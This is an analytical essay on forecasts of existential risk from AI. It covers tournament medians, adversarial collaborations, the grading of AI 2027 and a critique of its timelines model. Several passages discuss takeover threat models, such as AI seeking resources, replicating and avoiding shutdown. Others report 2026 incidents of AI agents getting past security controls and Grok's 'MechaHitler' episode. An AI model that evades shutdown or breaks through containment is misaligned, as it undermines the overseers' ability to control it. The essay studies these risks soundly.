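The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and the two groups exchanged arguments later in the process. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts on biological risks, there were 59 questions and the typical participant spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

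For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute replaced accuracy scores with a method called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who came closest to the others' actual answers got the best scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasoning.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians:

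| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. AI experts thought this about eight times as likely by 2100 as superforecasters did. Forecasters who argued for low probabilities pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and argued that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Those who argued for high probabilities replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and might act first to stop people from shutting it down.

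Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's estimates. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people mostly looked for support for what they already thought, since the outcomes were too far off for anyone to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

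Some of their evidence for this comes from the strongest believers in AI risk, who made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were. Someone surrounded by worried colleagues could easily make that mistake, though people tend to assume that others agree with them anyway.

The superforecasters may have had a similar blind spot. They beat the experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting each other's. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

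The people who were best at predicting other forecasters' estimates, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. If people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well, these estimates deserve extra weight. But the pattern may only show that people who knew the superforecasters' opinions well tended to share them.

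The tournament was also a weaker test of persuasion than its length suggests. AI was one of several subjects, and some participants later recalled that many people had lost energy by the time the two sides met, and that posting in the discussions was optional. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups could also partly reflect which experts took part, since about 42% of them had been to an EA meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

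Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, according to a reply under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The final median for that question was one in a million.

Very small probabilities are hard to interpret. When the institute surveyed the public, extinction estimates were about a million times lower if people answered in the form "1 in X" than if they answered in percentages. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less sensitive to the format, but nobody seems to have tested this in the tournament. The difference between 0.1% and 1% may therefore reflect how people handle small numbers as well as what they believe about AI.

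Different timelines explain only part of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates, and most of it comes from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and the median AI expert gave it 20%, as Hadshar reports in a companion post. When the institute asked both groups to assume AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

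### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the sceptics had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

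The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and several had strong forecasting records. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Wildeford took part in the study.

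The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world within decades, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. Everyone debated in an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

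| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 200 times the sceptics' at the end. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Persuasion seems to explain even less than these changes suggest. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed an estimate only to correct a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the public and political response to AI after GPT-4's release. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Only one of the six cited a better understanding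 of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the lack of movement. At the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used. The sceptics could explain, for example, why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and avoid being turned off. A few people in each group still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, so there may be a deeper understanding that a summary doesn't test.

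Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also seldom abandon their original theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Small changes in belief are therefore normal in such collaborations, even when the evidence is better than it is for a catastrophe decades away.

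### What they still disagreed about

Some of the groups' other forecasts were closer together than their headline estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

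The two groups disagreed sharply about when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, and thought that killing everyone would be very difficult. The concerned group thought instead about what humans did to large animals on most continents. They also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did.

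The definition of catastrophe explains a little of the gap. The study counted an event as existential only if it killed everyone, or if it kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large, prosperous population alive would not have counted, so the sceptics' 0.12% can't be compared with Lifland's 35% for takeover. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

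The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. The best was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of their disagreement on average, mostly because the concerned person would lower their estimate if the answer was no.

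Each group said it would learn a great deal from finding out whether its own peers had changed their minds. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 30% to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030. A sceptic with an extremely low estimate would not change it on the same news. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably respond to such a change because they saw it as a sign that their peers had learned something, not simply to conform. That makes the deference reasonable, but a mistake shared by a few respected people could still spread through a group.

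The choice of participants limits what the result can show about superforecasters in general. The sceptics had already finished the four-month tournament with estimates below 1%. A superforecaster who had been persuaded during the tournament to raise their estimate to 5% would not have qualified as a sceptic.

### Carlsmith's argument, step by step

Another group of superforecasters assessed the same report that Samotsvety had studied, Carlsmith's six-step case for an AI catastrophe by 2070. In September 2022, 21 of them read it and independently estimated the probability of each step. The organisers classed ten of them as AI experts. The superforecasters then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined in, and everyone could revise their estimates one last time in May 2023.

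The table gives the median for each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | AI experts, September 2022 | Others, September 2022 | Enlarged group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 40% |
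| Overall estimate | 0.15% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 1% |

The others' overall median is a range because three of them didn't give a single number. One of the three answered "20% or around 0%". The 18 who gave a single number had a median estimate of 0.3%, with a range from zero to 15%.

Knowing more about AI made no clear difference to the overall estimates. Three of the ten experts gave 5% or more, as did two of the eleven others, and the three lowest estimates all came from experts. The experts were more worried about how hard alignment would be, but less worried that misaligned systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage. Both groups were small and their answers varied widely, so the differences on individual steps could easily be due to chance.

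Multiplying the superforecasters' May medians for the first four steps gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from misaligned AI, close to the roughly 14% from Carlsmith's own figures. They disagreed far more about the last two steps, where the superforecasters' medians multiply to 2% and Carlsmith's figures to more than a third. Much of the superforecasters' scepticism was about whether such a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control, which Lifland thought likely.

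Some of the disagreement was also about whether losing control of AI would be a catastrophe. The May group gave this only a 40% chance. Anyone who had the same expectations about what AI will do, but thought losing control would almost certainly be a catastrophe, would have given a higher overall estimate.

A few forecasters gave overall estimates far above the product of the probabilities they gave for the six steps. That product was about 0.4% for the one at 15%, and less than 0.01% for another at 5%. They may have misread the conditions or distrusted the multiplication, as Soares did. Either way, the six-step format does not reliably show what someone believes.

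The group's overall median roughly tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, between September 2022 and May 2023. This is the largest proportional rise in any of these projects, and it came after the forecasters had discussed the argument as a team. But during those months new people joined the group, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The medians don't show how much the original 21 forecasters changed their estimates, or whether they did so because of the discussion or the news.

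The superforecasters and Samotsvety also answered nearly identical questions. In May 2023, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AI by 2200 at 6%, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. On the same assumption, Samotsvety had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, and its five members with less EA background had put it at 23%. Samotsvety's question was somewhat broader because it also covered catastrophes without a loss of control.

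The five still gave odds nearly five times as high as the other group's. Both groups were highly skilled and had worked through Carlsmith's argument and discussed it with teammates, so reading and discussing it can't be enough to produce an estimate of 23%. The five may have started higher, learned more from the discussion, or given more weight to their worried teammates.

### Have outsiders moved since 2022?

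AI has advanced a great deal since these projects ended, and people outside the field have heard about it too. If superforecasters who didn't join the field have also become more worried, that progress could explain some of the rise in estimates among those who did.

The best repeated measurements come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

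Superforecasters' average rose more than that of experts or the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The level that superforecasters most often picked as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later.

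Their timelines also look shorter than they did in 2022, although the questions have changed. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected that by 2060 an AI would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, assuming it arrived before 2100. The institute now defines AGI as AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of any mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Part of the difference comes from the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, because excluding later dates makes the median earlier.

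A rough calculation suggests that the shift is still real. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. Keeping the 60% and placing half of it before the 2047 median gives a 30% chance by 2047. That is a large increase for a date only four years later, though the people and definitions are different.

Superforecasters can raise their expectations of AI without raising their estimates of its risk. One who compares AI with electricity, for example, might expect it to be mostly good. Shorter timelines alone could not have raised the sceptics' risk estimates far, since the superforecasters' median for extinction rose only to 1% even when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The LEAP results make it more plausible that the sceptics would now give higher risk estimates, as Wildeford guessed in 2023, but they don't test this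 because the repeated question was about AI's importance.

The panel does help explain why Lifland shortened his timelines in early 2026. Superforecasters raised their expectations over a nine-month period that included his change, so some of it was probably a response to news that outsiders also found important. The panel doesn't help explain the apparent rise in Wildeford's risk estimate, because he gave his later estimate in June 2025, around the time of the first survey.

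### Eighty hours against a career

The sceptics who could explain the standard arguments accurately raised their odds of catastrophe by a factor of only 1.2. Going from their initial 0.1% to even 10% would have required a factor of about 110. This counts against the simplest version of the learning explanation, in which skilled forecasters become worried as soon as they hear the arguments explained properly.

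Longer study might still change forecasters' estimates. Eighty hours is two weeks of a full-time job, while Lifland and his colleagues worked on *AI 2027* for more than a year. People who use new systems every day and follow the research closely may gradually learn things they couldn't get from a reading list and some video calls. So far, though, experts have not made better short-term forecasts than superforecasters, despite knowing their subjects better. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

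Selection could also make good arguments look weak. If the forecasters who find the case for AI risk convincing take jobs in the field, a researcher who later recruits from the rest will see few people change their minds, even if the arguments persuaded many others at first. The adversarial collaboration comes close to this situation, because its sceptics had already heard four months of argument and remained unconvinced.

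The sceptics may also have been stubborn. They knew which side they were on and debated as members of it, and their forecasts would not resolve for decades. But the concerned group had the same reasons to resist changing its estimates, and political news prompted much of the change it did make. A fairer test will come if METR or a similar group finds by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. The sceptics said they would then raise their estimate to 1%, and if they leave it unchanged, stubbornness will be a much better explanation than it is now.

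## Did the forecasters who moved gain evidence that others lacked?

Full-time work on AI has given Lifland and his colleagues some evidence that outsiders didn't have, but most of it concerns how fast AI is improving. People who follow AI closely have forecast that progress fairly well, and better than superforecasters in the one direct comparison available. Nobody has shown that more accurate forecasters give higher risk estimates, and a good record of forecasting AI's abilities is weak evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

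### What full-time work adds

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours, which is enough time to read the main arguments but not to build a model of AI progress, publish it and get criticism from strangers. Lifland has done all of this, and the modelling changed his mind. He told AXRP that about a year before *AI 2027* came out, his median date for broadly superhuman AI was in the mid-2030s. It was around 2031 after METR released its time-horizon data and he worked on the team's timelines forecast.

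This looks like learning, because he can name what changed his mind. But the change also brought him closer to Kokotajlo's earlier date, as absorption would predict. A better sign of learning is that evidence has sometimes pushed the team the other way. When the team published *AI 2027*, it thought AI was already making programmers noticeably faster. METR then ran a randomised trial in which software developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project concluded that its estimate of the speedup in early 2025 had been too high.

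Lifland and his colleagues also see some evidence before the public does. For the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland used an unpublished evaluation of AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing which experiments to run. He raised two settings in the team's model by only about a tenth each, from 2.1 to 2.3 and from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo used a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research labour at AI companies 1.7 times as productive.

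Contact with company staff is harder to classify. A researcher who describes what an unreleased system can do gives the forecaster evidence, but a forecaster who changes an estimate just because a researcher says automation is close is deferring to the researcher's judgment. In April 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that some researchers he respected at AI companies kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI research would be automated sooner than he expected. He gave this limited weight because many other researchers expected it later.

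Writing a detailed scenario taught the team something about the danger itself. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had long enough to solve alignment even if it turned out to be hard, but couldn't make one seem realistic because it needed more cooperation between governments than the team thought plausible. In the hopeful ending they published, a pause of a few months happens to be enough. A forecaster who only estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps might never have run into this problem. However, this is only evidence about what a few authors found believable, and others might have managed to write a realistic version.

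### Lifland's ranking of whom to trust

In 2022, Lifland ranked people of great judgment who had studied AI risk at length above Samotsvety, and Samotsvety above superforecasters in general. This ranking favours the kind of work he later took up. By its standard, his own forecasts deserved more weight in 2026 than in 2022, simply because he had spent years on the subject. He published it before he took up that work, so he wasn't defending a job he already had. But the ranking supports his later views only if long study makes people more accurate about AI risk, which is the point in dispute.

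The ranking needs outside support, and forecasts that have already resolved could provide some. If long study of AI improves judgment, the people who have done it should at least be better at predicting AI.

### Forecasting a year of AI progress

AI Digest, the site Lifland co-founded, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

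| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
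| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecaster did well on the benchmarks. The biggest benchmark miss was Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score that might bring more scrutiny. The revenue forecast was worse, at about half the true figure. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19 billion.

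Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own systems. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

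The outcome was higher than the median forecast on five of the seven questions in the table, though only slightly on two of them. This is striking because the group already expected a lot from AI. Half the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's review of predictions made that January, also reports that the prediction for METR's time horizons already looked too low by early March.

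But specialists can also overreact to news. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The Epoch AI benchmark analyst who wrote up the survey had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought 75% was not unreasonable. The median forecast from newsletter readers was more accurate than the analyst's.

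The published analysis doesn't compare the accuracy of more worried and less worried forecasters. Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Since most respondents were worried, the group's good results can't show that worried people forecast better than calm ones. Epoch AI did compare respondents by timeline. On the benchmark questions, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 had an average score of 0.059, and those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014. That gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

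Two respondents' results are directly relevant to Lifland's circle. Ajeya Cotra, one of two people he gave as examples of the top of his ranking, came third, and Wildeford came 14th. If ranks were random, two people chosen beforehand would both finish in the top 14 only about once in a thousand surveys. But Epoch AI singled these two out after the results were in, and Wildeford already had a strong record on other subjects. We would need to know how equally skilled generalists without AI jobs did on the same questions before crediting his result to his work on AI.

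Cotra's third place is better evidence for the value of long study, since she specializes in AI forecasting. Her longer-range record is mixed. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her earlier model of AI timelines was roughly right about spending and chip prices. But the model assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. She had based the 30% estimate mainly on one study of an easy image-recognition task, though she had said it was the part of the model she was least sure of.

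### Who was less surprised after 2022?

Forecasts made further ahead are a harder test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* breaks down the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament by subject. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

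| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4. This still supports the idea that knowing a field helps in forecasting it, and the experts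 also gave higher estimates of AI risk.

The AI experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters about AI because they understood it better, or simply because they were more hopeful about technology in general and AI advanced quickly. Climate experts also expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

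Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the groups differed from each other by at most 0.18 standard deviations.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against claims that the best forecasters are either more worried or calmer than the rest. It also weakens one argument for low estimates. Tournament participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts had put the probability of extinction from AI below their groups' medians, but being good at predicting events had no such link with low estimates.

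The test isn't very powerful. It mixes AI questions with others on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and people's accuracy differs so little that a weak link with their risk estimates would be hard to detect. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

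### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each measure moved with the speed the scenario predicted. A score of 1 means that the two speeds matched, and 0.5 means that the measure moved half as fast as predicted. They found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

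The results behind the total varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. METR's time horizons were on pace with a typical run of the team's model that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the team's original graph, which contained an error.

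How to average these is a judgment call. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of all fifteen is 75%, and the median is 84%. To their credit, they chose the less flattering method, but they also wrote the predictions and picked the measures.

In August 2026 they raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't reflect AI progress alone. Their largest error was about public concern, which had hardly moved in the poll they used. In the scenario, China's government also merged its AI projects and rushed to acquire chips by mid-2026, but as far as the authors could tell, this hadn't happened.

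How much AI speeds up AI research is the measure that matters most to their forecasts, and the one they know least about. In February they scored it well behind the scenario. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a new estimate of the speed-up's starting level, and much less from how quickly it was growing. In August it still lagged far behind the other measures, partly for the same reason. Because the grade depends so much on a revised starting estimate, we can't yet use it to judge whether the authors understood AI research better than their critics.

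The scenario was faster than Lifland's own median, so slower progress is roughly what he expected. Even if the grading were perfect, a pace of 65% wouldn't mean that his personal forecast was a third too fast.

### What a critic found in the model

The sharpest outside criticism is of the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027*. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code and objected above all to one curve, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% of the weight.

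The curve starts with AI systems that can do tasks of 15 minutes. The first doubling of that length takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Ten doublings, to about 256 hours, take 29 months. Twenty doublings, to about 130 years of full-time work, take just under 40 months. The total never exceeds 45 months, no matter how many doublings follow, so the curve reaches infinity at 45 months.

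The curve does this from any starting point. A Reddit user ran the code with a starting length of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal accepts that a curve like this could still be a fair approximation over a short stretch, and the team switched to another method once AI passed a certain level. But the team then needed evidence for this particular shape, and titotal found very little. One of the team's arguments, about the shrinking delay between training a system and releasing it, counted against that shape if anything.

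Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, withdrew that argument, promised to correct a misleading graph and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended using judgment where data is missing. He also said that without the accelerating curve, the rest of the model would still give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. *The practical value of flawed models*, written in response to titotal, praises the critique and mentions that its own writer had already put the chance of such a curve at about zero. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* also values the critique, but finds its demand that every curve match past data too strict in places.

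Both sides nearly agreed on what the model is. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned some settings unintentionally to fit his existing beliefs, and that having so many free settings was a reason to distrust the model. Its output is therefore mostly a careful statement of his judgment. That judgment may still be good, but the roughly 300 lines of code give it less independent support than a reader might think.

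His later view of the curve rests on little data. In the original model he gave accelerating growth a 45% probability, partly because other people disagreed with him. By the time of the AXRP interview he gave it about 90%. He reasons that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, so the time horizon has to become infinite. He expects that as this approaches, AI systems' success rates will fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he said this didn't seem to be happening yet. His argument may be good, and a change that comes from an argument still counts as learning by the definition used here, but outsiders had the same argument available.

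### Being right about abilities is not being right about danger

Suppose that Lifland's forecasts of AI progress turn out to be excellent. How much should that raise anyone's estimate of AI takeover?

Less than it might seem, because the timeline was never the main disagreement. Lifland and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument both gave its timelines step 80%, though he used a later deadline. Multiplying all six steps gives 35% with Lifland's numbers and about 0.2% with the superforecasters' medians, a ratio of about 167. (Their own overall estimate was higher, at 1%.)

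The first step contributes nothing to that ratio, and the next two contribute little. Lifland's estimates were higher than theirs by a factor of 3.6 for misaligned systems causing a trillion dollars of damage, 16 for such damage growing into a permanent loss of control, and 2.4 for that loss being a catastrophe. The benchmark and revenue questions don't test any of these three estimates, so a forecaster could have predicted every 2025 score correctly and still be far wrong about whether people could regain control.

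Good forecasts of AI capabilities help indirectly in estimating the risk of catastrophe. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to make it safe, and a forecaster who correctly predicted fast progress deserves some extra trust on related subjects. But the tournament showed no link between accuracy and risk estimates, so the extra trust should be modest.

Predictions about alignment are hard to grade. A reader of the post grading *AI 2027* complained that its authors had marked benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but that nobody could mark a claim that a system was aligned until something went badly wrong. *AI 2027* does make one prediction about alignment that comes close to being gradable, which is that AI systems in public use would no longer misbehave as extremely as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them to. Lifland and Kokotajlo list a possible counterexample from 2025,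 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". They weren't sure whether it counted, because users had partly provoked it. If it counts, the scenario was too optimistic about visible misbehaviour in the short run.

Lifland is also much less sure what goals AI systems will have than what they will be able to do. He told AXRP that the goals the scenario gives its misaligned AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because exact goals are hard to predict. His high estimate doesn't depend on those specific goals, since he expects almost any unintended goals to turn out badly for people. Years of following AI progress don't test that general argument about power and values.

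### The AI agents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got past security controls look more relevant, because they at least concern what AI systems do when people try to contain them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead graded *AI 2027*'s prediction that the leading company would by then be protected against cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees. They judged that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of that level because the companies were "not secure against" current AI agents yet. They added that the companies might be doing better at the narrower task of stopping anyone from stealing the AI systems themselves.

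This is a judgment about company security, and they didn't give a new risk estimate with it. An agent that breaks through a barrier may be pursuing a goal its developers never intended, or it may be taking the shortest route to finish a badly specified task. Either would show that companies can't fully control their systems, but an unintended goal would be much stronger evidence for the kind of misalignment the takeover argument describes.

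It would be generous to assume that such incidents made someone certain of two of Carlsmith's steps, that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will do enormous damage. On that assumption, Lifland's estimate would rise from 35% to 52%, and the product of the superforecasters' probabilities for each step would rise from 0.2% to 1.4%. The superforecasters could accept both steps and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because they expected people to recover.

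If people contain an incident, that is also evidence on that last point, and it could lower an estimate. Lifland acknowledged in 2022 that a big enough early disaster might alert people to the danger. If he became certain of the damage but lowered the chance of permanent disempowerment from 80% to 70% because people had responded well, his total would fall from 35% to 34%.

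## How can a community raise a forecaster's estimate without new evidence?

A forecaster can become more worried by joining a worried group, even if everyone in it is honest and nobody tells her what to think. She may count the same evidence more than once because several colleagues repeat it, hear more arguments for one side than the other, or adopt the group's starting assumptions. Any of these could greatly raise a low estimate of the chance of AI takeover. Wildeford's published estimates fit this explanation fairly well, but Lifland's and Sempere's fit it poorly.

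### Counting one report five times

Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% on AI takeover and takes a job with five colleagues who all think it likely. She respects them, so she assumes each would be twice as likely to hold that opinion in a world where a takeover is coming as in one where it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds start at 1 to 19, and doubling them five times gives 32 to 19, or about 63%.

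This is correct only if the five colleagues reached their opinions separately. If they all rely on one report and add nothing to it, she has one piece of evidence, so her odds should be 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Two separate sources should bring her estimate to 17%, and three to 30%. Even a small miscount, such as mistaking one source for three, would therefore raise her estimate from 9.5% to 30%, which is an ordinary estimate among people who work on AI risk.

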